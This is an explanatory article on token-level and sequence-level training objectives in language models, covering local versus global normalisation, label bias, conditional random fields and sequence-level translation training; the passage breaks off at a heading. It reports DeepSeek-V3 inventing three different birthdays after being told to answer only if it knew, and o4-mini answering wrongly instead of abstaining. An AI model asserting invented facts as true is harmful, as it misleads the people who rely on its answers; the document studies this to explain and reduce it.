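# Sequence-level and token-level objectives, and what they do to fabrication in language models

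## Scoring text one token at a time and as a whole

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it produces a reply by choosing one small unit of text after another, and developers train it mostly on predicting the next unit in very large collections of writing. The replies are usually fluent, but some contain a fabrication, which is a specific false statement presented as fact without a basis for it. Much of the literature calls this "hallucination" instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

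*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) attributes fabrication and several other faults to next-token prediction, and surveys methods that would replace it. Kalai and colleagues think that generating text one token at a time explains little. Leaving computation aside, they think it matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Judging between these views requires defining some terms, partly because "token-level" and "sequence-level" each have several meanings.

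### Tokens, the chain rule and the training loss

The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the network takes the text so far and outputs one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

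$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp s(x, y_{<t}, v)}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} \exp s(x, y_{<t}, u)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply already in place, $s$ is the logit and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a complete reply as a product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), gives a small example. If "The" has probability 0.04 at the start of a text, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and the end-of-text marker has probability 0.22 after "The best", then the complete text "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

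For training, developers take text that somebody has already written and adjust the network to make that text more probable. The quantity they minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a biography in the training data gives a birthday as 14-11, and treat the day and the month as one token each. The loss term for the day depends on the probability the network gave to 14. The term for the month depends on the probability it gave to 11 following the correct 14, even if the network had given 03 the highest probability as the day. Always supplying the correct preceding text in this way is called teacher forcing. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that teacher forcing follows directly from applying log-likelihood to a product of conditional probabilities,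 so it is not an added trick. At generation time no correct text is available, so the network continues from its own earlier tokens. This mismatch between training and generation is known as exposure bias.

The standard token-level objective is a sum in which each term scores one next token, given the correct text before it. The sum equals the negative log-probability of the complete text. Aboulalaâ shows that fitting the distribution over whole sequences is the same task as fitting all the next-token distributions together, each weighted by how often its context occurs. Token-by-token training therefore takes the whole sequence into account. It doesn't take truth into account, because the loss only compares the model with a body of text, and a false sentence can be typical of that text.

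### Local and global normalisation

Applying the softmax at every step is local normalisation: the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one each time. Global normalisation adds up the scores along a complete output, exponentiates the total, and divides once, by the sum of the same quantity over every possible output. With the same token scores $s$, the two look like this:

$$p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t} s(x, y_{<t}, y_t)}{\prod_{t} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \exp s(x, y_{<t}, v)} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{global}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t} s(x, y_{<t}, y_t)}{\sum_{y'} \exp \sum_{t} s(x, y'_{<t}, y'_t)}$$

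The numerators are identical, and only the denominators differ. The local denominator is a product of $T$ separate sums and changes with the tokens already chosen. The global denominator is a single number for the prompt, the partition function $Z(x)$, which every candidate reply shares. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, describe local normalisation as the special case in which the factors are arranged so that $Z$ equals one automatically. However, a locally normalised model must distribute all the probability of a partial output among its continuations, even if they all score badly. In some older tagging models this produces label bias, where the model cannot mark down a path when later evidence contradicts it.

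A globally normalised model can assign a single score to a complete output, without scoring individual tokens. The output's energy is the negative of this score, and models of this kind are called energy-based models.

Globally normalised models are hard to train and sample from because their partition function, $Z$, has one term for every possible output. With $V$ tokens to choose from at each of $T$ positions, there are $V^T$ possible outputs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a reply of ten tokens, that makes about $10^{47}$ terms. Local normalisation of the same reply takes ten sums of 50,000 terms, or half a million terms in all. The large sum is a problem in training because the model's log-likelihood contains $\log Z$, which *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) calls intractable in many cases. For generation, according to Blondel and colleagues, drawing a sample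 from an energy-based model typically requires Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of slow iterative methods that in practice stop before converging.

All this expense does not buy a larger set of distributions. Cotterell and colleagues prove that every language model, however its designers normalised it, has an equivalent local form. The proof uses prefix probabilities. Let $\pi(y_{\le t})$ be the total probability of all texts that begin with $y_{\le t}$. The next-token probability is then

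$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi(y_{<t})}$$

Each $\pi$ already accounts for every possible continuation, so a locally normalised model with the right logits accounts for them as fully as a globally normalised one. But computing those logits from a global score means summing over the continuations, which takes the same exponential amount of computation, and a trained network can only approximate the logits.

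### Choosing an output

A model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure turns them into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Because the draws are random, the same question about a person's birthday can get a different answer on each attempt.

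Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable reply, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods. Suppose a model writing a date gives the day 03 a probability of 0.6 and the day 14 a probability of 0.4. After 03, the probability is spread over many months, and the most likely has only 0.3. After 14, the month 11 has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks 03 and produces a date with a probability of 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3), although 14-11 has a probability of 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9).

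Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs, $B$ in total. At each step it extends them all, ranks the extensions by their summed log-probability, and keeps the best $B$. With $B = 2$ it finds 14-11 in the example. Every additional token lowers the sum, which favours short outputs, so practitioners often divide the sum by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where there is close to a single correct output. Beam search looks for a probable sequence, but a more probable birthday is not necessarily better supported by evidence.

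### Four separate choices

"Token-level versus sequence-level" can refer to any of four decisions. The first is whether scores are normalised at each step or once for the whole sequence. The second is whether the training loss compares single next tokens with a reference text, or complete outputs with each other or with a score. The third is how the system selects its output at generation time. The fourth, which concerns content rather than form, is what the score rewards. This might be resemblance to a corpus, human approval, correctness, or a willingness to say "I don't know". All the combinations in the table below exist, and some differ in only one column.

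| System | Normalisation | What training compares | Selection | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with sampling | Each step | Next tokens with a corpus | Random draw, token by token | Resemblance to the corpus |
| The same model with beam search | Each step | Next tokens with a corpus | Search for a probable whole output | Resemblance to the corpus |
| Globally normalised parser | Once, over all outputs | The correct analysis with its rivals | Beam search | Agreement with human annotation |
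| Chat model after training on preferences | Each step | Complete replies, by one score each | Random draw, token by token | Human approval |
| Model trained with credit for abstaining | Each step | Complete replies, by one score each | Random draw, token by token | Correct answers, and some credit for "I don't know" |

Normalisation can also come up after training. Some decoders discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so the remaining probabilities no longer sum to one. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) distinguishes rescaling the probabilities at every step from rescaling them once over all complete texts. Neither method changes the underlying model.

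The chat model in the fourth row deserves a closer look, since it is a locally normalised model with a sequence-level reward, and it is easy to assume that the one excludes the other. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest form of the update, known as REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model samples a complete reply $y$. A reward model, which is a network usually trained on human preferences, or a verifier, which is a program or model that judges correctness, gives the reply one score $R$. Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the average score for that prompt, gives a positive or negative number that multiplies the gradient for every token in the reply. The softmax at each step does not change. If a long biography scores above the baseline but includes an invented birthday, the update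 raises the probability of the invented date along with the rest of the text. This formula does not solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which tokens were responsible for the score.

More elaborate methods divide the score among tokens. In the widely used algorithm PPO, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it, the final token receives the entire reward, and earlier tokens receive only a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from a reference model's. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of partial replies, and the algorithm uses those estimates to assign credit to earlier tokens. The training objective looks token-level again, though the reward is still for the whole reply. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) makes the relation between token-level and sequence-level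 objectives precise for a simpler objective. Let $\delta_t$ be the relative change in the probability of token $t$ since the model generated the reply. The probability of the whole reply has then changed by a factor of $\prod_t (1+\delta_t)$, which is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ when all the $\delta_t$ are small. The token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, and the approximation is good only while the model stays near the version that produced the samples.

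Global normalisation comes back in through the target of this training. Blondel and colleagues recall a standard result: when the objective is reward minus a KL penalty, the best possible distribution over replies is

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp R(x,y')}$$

The denominator is a partition function over all replies, so developers who train a chat model this way are fitting a locally normalised model to a globally normalised target that they could not sample from directly.

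*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning only the reward for "I don't know" shifted the balance between accurate answers and fabricated ones. What the score rewards can therefore affect fabrication even when the scoring method stays the same. This makes it harder to show that sequence-level training itself reduces fabrication, because switching from per-token to whole-reply scoring usually also changes what is rewarded, and either change could be responsible.

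### Fabrication, abstention and calibration

A model that has no information about Kalai's birthday can still give a date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. It can also abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", or give a vaguer answer between the two, such as "sometime in autumn". If the model answers 3 July, that is a fabrication because the date is specific, false and has no basis. Giving different answers across repeated attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three dates, is a common sign of fabrication. A false date that the model reproduces from a misprint in an encyclopaedia does have a basis, so strictly speaking it is a different kind of error. Most tests do not distinguish between these errors and count both as wrong answers.

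Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the classic example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model's confidence can be what it states in words or the probability it assigns to an answer. The distinction matters in the birthday example, where a model that assigns 1/365 to every date has perfectly calibrated probabilities. A reply sampled from that model still gives a single date without expressing any uncertainty, and is wrong 364 times in 365.

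Honest generation here means asserting only what the model has grounds for and signalling doubt otherwise. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not measure this. A model that guesses a birthday correctly gets full marks, and one that says "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that gives a wrong date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's own guidance instead ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

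OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate across all questions, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for the newer model.

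## Label bias in tagging and parsing models, 1991 to 2016

Researchers first met label bias in speech recognition. Recognisers around 1990 often relied on hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the output of a chain of unobserved states, such as phonemes. For each slice of sound $x_t$, a hidden Markov model multiplies two probabilities: that of moving from the previous state to state $s_t$, and that of state $s_t$ producing the sound. Some of the early systems that combined these models with neural networks used a single factor instead, the probability of the next state given the previous state and the sound:

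$$\underbrace{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{hidden Markov model}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, x_t)}_{\text{discriminative version}}$$

In a hidden Markov model, a sound that fits a state badly lowers the score of every path through that state. In the discriminative version, the probabilities of the next states sum to one whatever the sound is, so if a sound fits none of them, the score doesn't reflect the poor fit. Bottou devoted a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste* (1991), to this problem, which took another three years to solve. *Structured Learning Systems*, Bottou's short account of his research, credits the solution to Chris Burges and John Denker.

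*Document Analysis with Transducers* (Bottou, Bengio and Le Cun, 1996) describes the same problem in machines that read cheques. The boundaries between characters are not known in advance, so the machine tries several ways of cutting up the image and passes the pieces, some of which are not characters, to a character recogniser. Suppose a stray vertical stroke scores −8 as a "1" and −14 as each of the other nine digits, while a well-written "1" scores 6 as a "1" and 0 as each of the others. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so it gives both images a probability of 0.98 of being a "1". The stroke's low scores showed that it was not a digit, but normalising removed that information.

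Their remedy was to add up unnormalised scores through all the stages of the system and to normalise, if at all, only over complete readings of the cheque. Bottou and Le Cun (2005), in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, report that a system built this way read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. The new system's components were also trained to work together, so the improvement cannot all be due to late normalisation. Banks began using the system in June 1996, and Bottou, in *Graph Transducer Networks explained*, says it later read about a billion cheques a year.

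### "rib" and "rob"

The name "label bias" comes from *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001), which is about labelling sequences, for example by marking each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. A popular tool for this was the maximum-entropy Markov model (MEMM), which applies a softmax at each step to choose the next state from the current state and observation. The MEMM has the same form as the discriminative speech model above.

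They explain the fault with a small network, adapted from Bottou's thesis, that decides whether a three-letter word is "rib" or "rob". From the start state, the letter r can lead to state 1 or state 4. State 1 leads only to state 2, on the path for "rib", and state 4 leads only to state 5, on the path for "rob". Both paths end in the same final state after the letter b. Suppose 55% of the training words were "rob", and the model now reads r, i, b.

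| Letter read | Probability on the "rib" path | Probability on the "rob" path |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| i | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Whole path | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The error occurs in the second row. In training, the letter i almost never followed state 4, so the score for moving from state 4 to state 5 on an i may be very low. But state 4 has only one outgoing transition, so the softmax divides the exponential of that score by itself and gets 1, and all the probability that reached state 4 moves on to state 5. The middle letter, the only one that distinguishes the words, therefore has no effect. Every number in the table would be the same for r, o, b, so the model chooses "rob" for every input.

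Bottou called this "conservation of score mass". An observation can change how a state divides its probability among its successors, but not the total. In the extreme case, a state with only one successor gives it all the probability whatever the input, and the input has almost as little effect when one successor is nearly certain. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) describes a related effect in systems that translate sentences into a formal language, where the grammar allows more actions at some steps than at others. An uninformed choice gives each action a probability of 0.5 when there are two and 0.1 when there are ten. The model therefore tends to favour early actions that lead to small sets of options later, whether or not the sentence supports them.

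A hidden Markov model with the same states would get "rib" right, because its path probabilities also include the probability of each letter. If state 4 produces the letter i with a probability of only 1/32, the probability of the "rob" path is divided by 32. Lafferty and colleagues mention two repairs that Bottou had discussed. One is to merge states 1 and 4, so that the paths separate only at the distinguishing letter. This is not always possible, and it can greatly increase the number of states. The other is to allow every transition and learn the structure in training, which discards what the designers already knew about it.

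### Conditional random fields

The solution that Lafferty and colleagues proposed was to stop normalising at each state. In a conditional random field, or CRF, each label depends on the whole input and on its neighbouring labels, and given those it is independent of all other labels. When the labels form a chain, the probability of a complete labelling $y$ for an input $x$ of $n$ symbols is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} s_i(y_{i-1}, y_i, x)$$

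where $y_0$ and $y_{n+1}$ are fixed start and stop markers. Each score $s_i$ is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the current word has a capital letter and the label is "proper noun". Training sets the weights. The scores can be any real numbers, and the only normalisation is the single division by the partition function $Z(x)$.

In the "rib" example, the two transitions out of the start state can keep their weights of 0.45 and 0.55, while the letter i gives the transition out of state 1 a score of +2 and the transition out of state 4 a score of −2. All other scores are 0. The "rib" path then has a weight of 0.45 × $e^{2}$, or about 3.33, and the "rob" path has a weight of 0.55 × $e^{-2}$, or about 0.07. Dividing the "rib" weight by the sum of the two gives "rib" a probability of 0.98. If the signs are reversed for the letter o, "rob" gets slightly more than 0.98 when the input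 is r, o, b. State 4 still has only one outgoing transition, but a letter that fits it badly now lowers the weight of the whole path.

The partition function $Z(x)$ is easy to compute here because each score involves only two neighbouring labels. For each position, the exponentiated scores form a matrix with one row and one column per label, and multiplying these matrices together gives $Z(x)$. With 45 labels, a sentence of 20 words has about $10^{33}$ possible labellings, but the multiplication takes only about 40,000 steps. This shortcut does not work for a language model whose scores depend on the entire preceding output.

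To test the repair, Lafferty and colleagues generated data from a noisy version of the "rib"/"rob" network. Each state produced its own letter with probability 29/32 and each of the three other letters with probability 1/32. They trained an MEMM and a CRF with identical states on 2,000 samples and tested them on 500. In a typical run the CRF had an error rate of 4.6% and the MEMM 42%, which is close to the rate expected from guessing between the two words. Some errors were unavoidable for either model because the noise sometimes swapped the i and the o.

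The difference was much smaller on real text. On the Penn Treebank, English text labelled by hand with 45 parts of speech, the MEMM mislabelled 6.37% of words, a hidden Markov model 5.69% and the CRF 5.55%. Adding a few spelling features, such as capital letters, hyphens and common endings, lowered the MEMM's error rate to 4.81% and the CRF's to 4.27%. These features helped the MEMM about twice as much as switching to global normalisation would have. Klein and Manning (2002), in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, found that label bias caused only some of the errors in MEMM-type taggers. Other independence assumptions in these models also suited language badly.

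CRFs were also slow to train. The MEMM with spelling features needed about 100 training passes, while the corresponding CRF needed 1,000 even when it started from the MEMM's trained weights. When it started from neutral weights, the CRF had not converged after 2,000 passes.

### A proof that local models can express less

The "rib"/"rob" network fails partly because two of its states have only one outgoing transition each. A theorem shows that choosing different states would not remove the underlying limitation. Smith and Johnson (2007) proved it for MEMMs in *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*, using an example from Michael Collins. Andor, Alberti and colleagues, including Collins, later generalised the theorem in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*.

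The theorem concerns models that read an input $x_1 \dots x_n$ and make one decision $y_i$ at each position. Its one condition is that the score of a decision depends only on the earlier decisions and the input up to that position, $x_1 \dots x_i$, though it may depend on these in any way. The condition applies to both the local model, $p_L$, and the global model, $p_G$. Their formulas are the ones given earlier for local and global normalisation, except that each score is now $s(x_{\le i}, y_{<i}, y_i)$.

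Under this condition, the distributions that local models can express are a strict subset of those that global models can express.

The short half of the proof shows that global models can express everything that local models can. Any local model can be turned into a global one by using the logarithms of its probabilities as scores. Exponentiating the sum of the scores along a path then gives that path's probability under the local model. These probabilities already add up to one, so dividing by $Z$ changes nothing.

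The other half needs a distribution that only a global model can express. An example comes from a language with just two sentences, "a b c", correctly tagged A B C, and "a b e", correctly tagged A D E. The word b is ambiguous until the next word arrives.

For the global model, add $\alpha$ to the score for every pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the data (A–B, B–C, A–D, D–E), and another $\alpha$ for every word with a tag it has in the data. On the input "a b c", the tags A B C earn $\alpha$ for each of two tag pairs and three words, which makes $5\alpha$. The tags A D E earn only $4\alpha$, because c never has the tag E. No other sequence earns more than $4\alpha$ either. There are five tags, hence 125 sequences of length three, so

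$$p_G(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) \;\ge\; \frac{e^{5\alpha}}{e^{5\alpha} + 124\, e^{4\alpha}} = \frac{1}{1 + 124\, e^{-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 10$ this is above 0.99, and it approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The same holds for A D E on the input "a b e". So the two correct answers can both have probabilities close to 1, which sum to nearly 2.

For a local model, write out the same two probabilities:

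$$p_L(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a})\; p(\text{B} \mid \text{A, a b})\; p(\text{C} \mid \text{A B, a b c})$$

$$p_L(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a})\; p(\text{D} \mid \text{A, a b})\; p(\text{E} \mid \text{A D, a b e})$$

The middle factors condition on exactly the same things, the tag A and the words "a b". They are probabilities of two alternatives at one step, so they sum to at most one. The remaining factors cannot exceed one, and so

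$$p_L(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) + p_L(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) \le 1$$

No local model can match the global one, however large its network. A local model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct tags for one sentence can assign at most 0.1 to the correct tags for the other.

The theorem is about probabilities, so a local model can sometimes still rank the right answer first. Suppose it gives B and D a probability of 0.5 each. If the word c then comes after the tag D, the model could give each of the five tags a probability of 0.2. The path A B C would have a probability of 0.5 and the best path through D only 0.1, so a search over complete paths would find the right tags. However, the usual training does not teach the model to do this, because it supplies only correct histories, in which the tag D never comes before c. Andor and colleagues accordingly describe the ability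 of local models to revise earlier decisions as often "very weak".

### Lookahead, complete inputs and joint models

Letting each decision depend on a fixed number of later words doesn't remove the problem. One word of lookahead would fix this example, because the model would have access to the c or the e when tagging b, but the problem returns with "a b b c" and "a b b e", tagged A B B C and A D D E. When the model tags the first b, it has access only to "a b b" in both cases, so the same inequality follows. For a lookahead of $k$ words, $k+1$ copies of b are enough to cause the problem. Smith and Johnson prove the same result for MEMMs and add that letting the model look further back doesn't help either.

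The gap disappears if every decision can depend on the complete input. The product of the probabilities $p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_1 \dots x_n)$ is then the chain rule, which makes no independence assumption and can express any distribution over outputs. In the example, the model would give B a probability of 1 when the sentence ends in c and D a probability of 1 when it ends in e. Andor and colleagues caution that using more of the input requires more powerful learning algorithms and perhaps more training data. Translation systems with an encoder can usually base every decision on the complete input, because the encoder processes the entire source sentence before the system produces the first output word. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) concludes that local and global versions of such systems are equally expressive in principle if the encoder is powerful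 enough.

The theorem also covers only conditional models, which assign probabilities to outputs given an input. Joint models, which assign probabilities to the input and output together, behave differently, as Andor and colleagues note. A hidden Markov model, which is a locally normalised joint model, could give each of the two tagged sentences a probability of 0.5 and everything else zero. The probability of the tagging A B C given the words "a b c" is then its joint probability, 0.5, divided by the total probability of those words, also 0.5, which gives 1. Observing c rules out the tag D because the model assigns probabilities to words as well as tags. This division normalises over complete taggings, even though the model's own parameters sum to one at every step.

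Smith and Johnson prove this equivalence for a much larger family, context-free grammars, which build sentences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. In a probabilistic grammar, the probabilities of the rules for each symbol sum to one. In a weighted grammar, rules can have any positive weights, and a partition function normalises over complete trees. Both kinds can represent the same set of distributions over parse trees for a given sentence. When the partition function is finite, Zhiyi Chi's conversion multiplies each rule's weight by the total weight of everything that could grow from its right-hand side, then divides by the total for its left-hand symbol. Prefix probabilities turn a globally normalised language model into a local one in the same way.

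Global normalisation therefore cannot explain why CRFs beat hidden Markov models. With the same features, the two define the same conditional distributions, provided the hidden Markov model's word probabilities may depend on the transition as well as the state. Smith and Johnson attribute any advantage of CRFs to the training procedure or to additional features. MEMMs are less expressive than either. The monograph *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) nevertheless states that label bias also occurs in unconditional sequence models, which assign probabilities to text without a separate input. For the grammars that Smith and Johnson cover, such a bias would have to come from training or from limits on the features, since locally normalised unconditional models are as expressive as globally normalised ones.

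### Training with a beam and early updates

Andor and colleagues applied global normalisation to neural networks whose scores depend on the entire history of decisions. The matrix method cannot compute the sum $Z$ for such scores, so they approximated it with beam search.

During training the program decodes each sentence with a beam of, say, 32 partial outputs, and checks at every step whether the correct partial output is still among them. If the correct one drops out at step $j$, decoding stops and the network gets an update immediately. This is an early update. Let $S_j(y)$ be the total score of the first $j$ decisions of $y$, let $y^*$ be the correct output, and let $\mathcal{B}_j$ contain the paths in the beam plus the correct one. The loss is

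$$L = -S_j(y^*) + \log \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{B}_j} \exp S_j(y')$$

Suppose the beam holds two wrong paths, with scores of 3 and 2.5, and the correct path has just dropped out with a score of 2. Among these three, the correct path has a probability of 0.19, and the loss is 1.68. The update raises the correct path's score and lowers the other two, lowering the higher-scoring one more. If the correct path stays in the beam to the end of the sentence, the same formula applies to the complete outputs in the final beam.

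Andor and colleagues, too, first trained the network with the ordinary local loss and then continued with the global one. This reached the same accuracy as global training alone in much less time.

### What global normalisation gained in practice

They tested the method on tagging, sentence compression and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their parser works through a sentence from left to right and makes two decisions per word. The table gives percentages. The parsing score is the share of words linked to the correct word, and the compression score is the share of sentences shortened exactly as in the reference.

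| Task | Local, greedy | Local, beam search | Global, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing without lookahead | 76.96 | 81.35 | 93.60 |
| Parsing with lookahead, *Wall Street Journal* | 92.95 | 93.59 | 94.61 |
| Tagging, average over all test sets | 97.29 | 97.30 | 97.47 |
| Sentence compression | 30.51 | 31.19 | 35.16 |

The parser without lookahead satisfies the theorem's condition. In that setting, the local model with beam search scored 12 points below the global model and only 4 points above the local model with greedy decoding. When Andor and colleagues gave both models full lookahead, the local one rose to 93.07 and the global one only to 94.01. Nearly all of the 12-point gap therefore arose because the local model had no access to later words when it made each decision. The tagger's features included the three words on either side, and global normalisation raised its score by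 0.17 points on average but did not improve it on the *Wall Street Journal* test set.

Sentence compression, where the model marks each word as "keep" or "drop", produced the clearest single case of label bias. For a sentence about the former Pakistani leader Pervez Musharraf appearing in court, greedy decoding with the local model produced a sensible result with a probability of 0.13. Beam search worked correctly and found a more probable output under the same model, at 0.16, but that output dropped every word. The global model gave the empty output a probability below 0.0001.

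The local and global models in these comparisons differ in training as well as normalization. The local model trains only on correct histories, while the global model trains against the wrong paths in its own beam, so it also gets practice with its own mistakes. This practice is relevant to exposure bias, which the 2024 monograph attributes to the way a model is trained and not to the model itself. In another experiment, on the parser's development data, applying the global loss only to the final layer raised accuracy from 93.32% to 93.45%, while applying it to all layers raised accuracy to 94.38%. Andor and colleagues argue that practice with mistakes is unlikely to cure label bias by itself, because label bias comes from limits on what local models can express. The theorem supports them for the parser without lookahead. It doesn't show how much of the remaining one-point gap is due to label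 bias, because it doesn't cover models that see the complete input.

A model can also keep local normalisation if it has an explicit way to mark an analysis as wrong. Andor and colleagues cite parsers by Yazdani and Henderson (2015) and by Vaswani and Sagae (2016) that add a step after each decision to estimate whether the structure built so far is correct. A low estimate lowers the path's score, which an ordinary local model cannot do directly. These parsers improved considerably on plain local ones but remained less accurate than the fully global parser.

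### Truth lies outside the theorem

In all of these tasks, the correct output is an analysis or a shortened version of the input sentence, and the theorem concerns how probabilities can change with the evidence in that sentence, not whether a generated statement is true. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday contains no later word that rules out 3 July the way c rules out the tag D. If the training text does not establish the date either, a globally normalised model fitted to that text has no more basis for an answer than a locally normalised one, and it can put just as much probability on the wrong day. Whether label bias affects current language models at all is a separate question, since they process the whole prompt before producing the first token of a reply.

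## Training translation systems on whole outputs, 2015 to 2020

Machine translation provided the first direct test of whether a sequence-level objective reduces fabrication. By 2015 researchers were building translation systems from two neural networks, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. They trained these systems with the usual token-level loss but judged the finished translations by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

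### Exposure bias and two remedies

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues introduced the term "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They were concerned that errors can accumulate, because one wrong word puts the decoder in a context unlike those it trained on, where another mistake is more likely. They also objected to training with a loss that scores single words when BLEU scores whole outputs.

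Scheduled sampling, an existing remedy, sometimes feeds the decoder its own previous word during training. The target is still the next word of the reference, which may not fit what the decoder has produced. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the decoder has produced "I took a walk", it is trained to write "walk" again.

MIXER, the method Ranzato and colleagues proposed, scores complete outputs instead. It uses REINFORCE, the update given earlier, with BLEU or a similar measure as the reward. REINFORCE alone never converged in a reasonable time, because choosing at random among some 10,000 words at each step almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. MIXER therefore starts from a model trained on likelihood. REINFORCE first replaces likelihood training for the last two or three words of each sentence, then for gradually more, until it covers the whole output.

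The table gives their results with greedy decoding, as BLEU scores for translation and captions and ROUGE-2 scores for summaries. ROUGE-2 measures overlap in two-word sequences.

| Task | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Summarisation | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Image captions | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without any sequence-level reward. In summarisation, scheduled sampling lowered the score, and only MIXER improved on the model trained on likelihood. However, MIXER had the advantage of training on the measure used to test it. Its summaries scored 9.32 on BLEU when BLEU was the reward, but only 5.80 when the reward was ROUGE-2, below the likelihood model's 8.16.

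Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, added label bias to the list of faults and removed the softmax. Their decoder gives each partial output an unnormalised score $f$. During training it runs beam search with $K$ candidates and incurs a loss whenever the correct partial output fails to beat the lowest-ranked candidate, $\hat y^{(K)}$, by a margin of 1:

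$$L = \sum_{t} \Delta_t \left[\, 1 - f(y_{\le t}) + f(\hat y^{(K)}_{\le t}) \,\right]$$

The weight $\Delta_t$ is zero when the margin holds. Otherwise it is positive and can depend on how bad the competing candidate is. At the last step, the correct output must outscore the best wrong candidate, not just the lowest-ranked one. After each violation, the search restarts from the correct partial output, so the decoder trains on the rest of the sentence too. Early updates, which had worked for the parsers described above, worked poorly here.

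With a beam of five, this training raised translation BLEU from 24.03 to 26.36. On the development data, weighting mistakes by sentence-level BLEU gave 28.45, and weighting them all equally gave 28.21, so the BLEU weighting added little. The rest of the improvement could come from practice with wrong candidates or from removing the softmax. Wiseman and Rush did not separate these two effects by training a locally normalised model in the same way. The method was also slower, processing 1,458 tokens a second with a training beam of six, compared with 13,038 for ordinary training.

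### Minimum risk training

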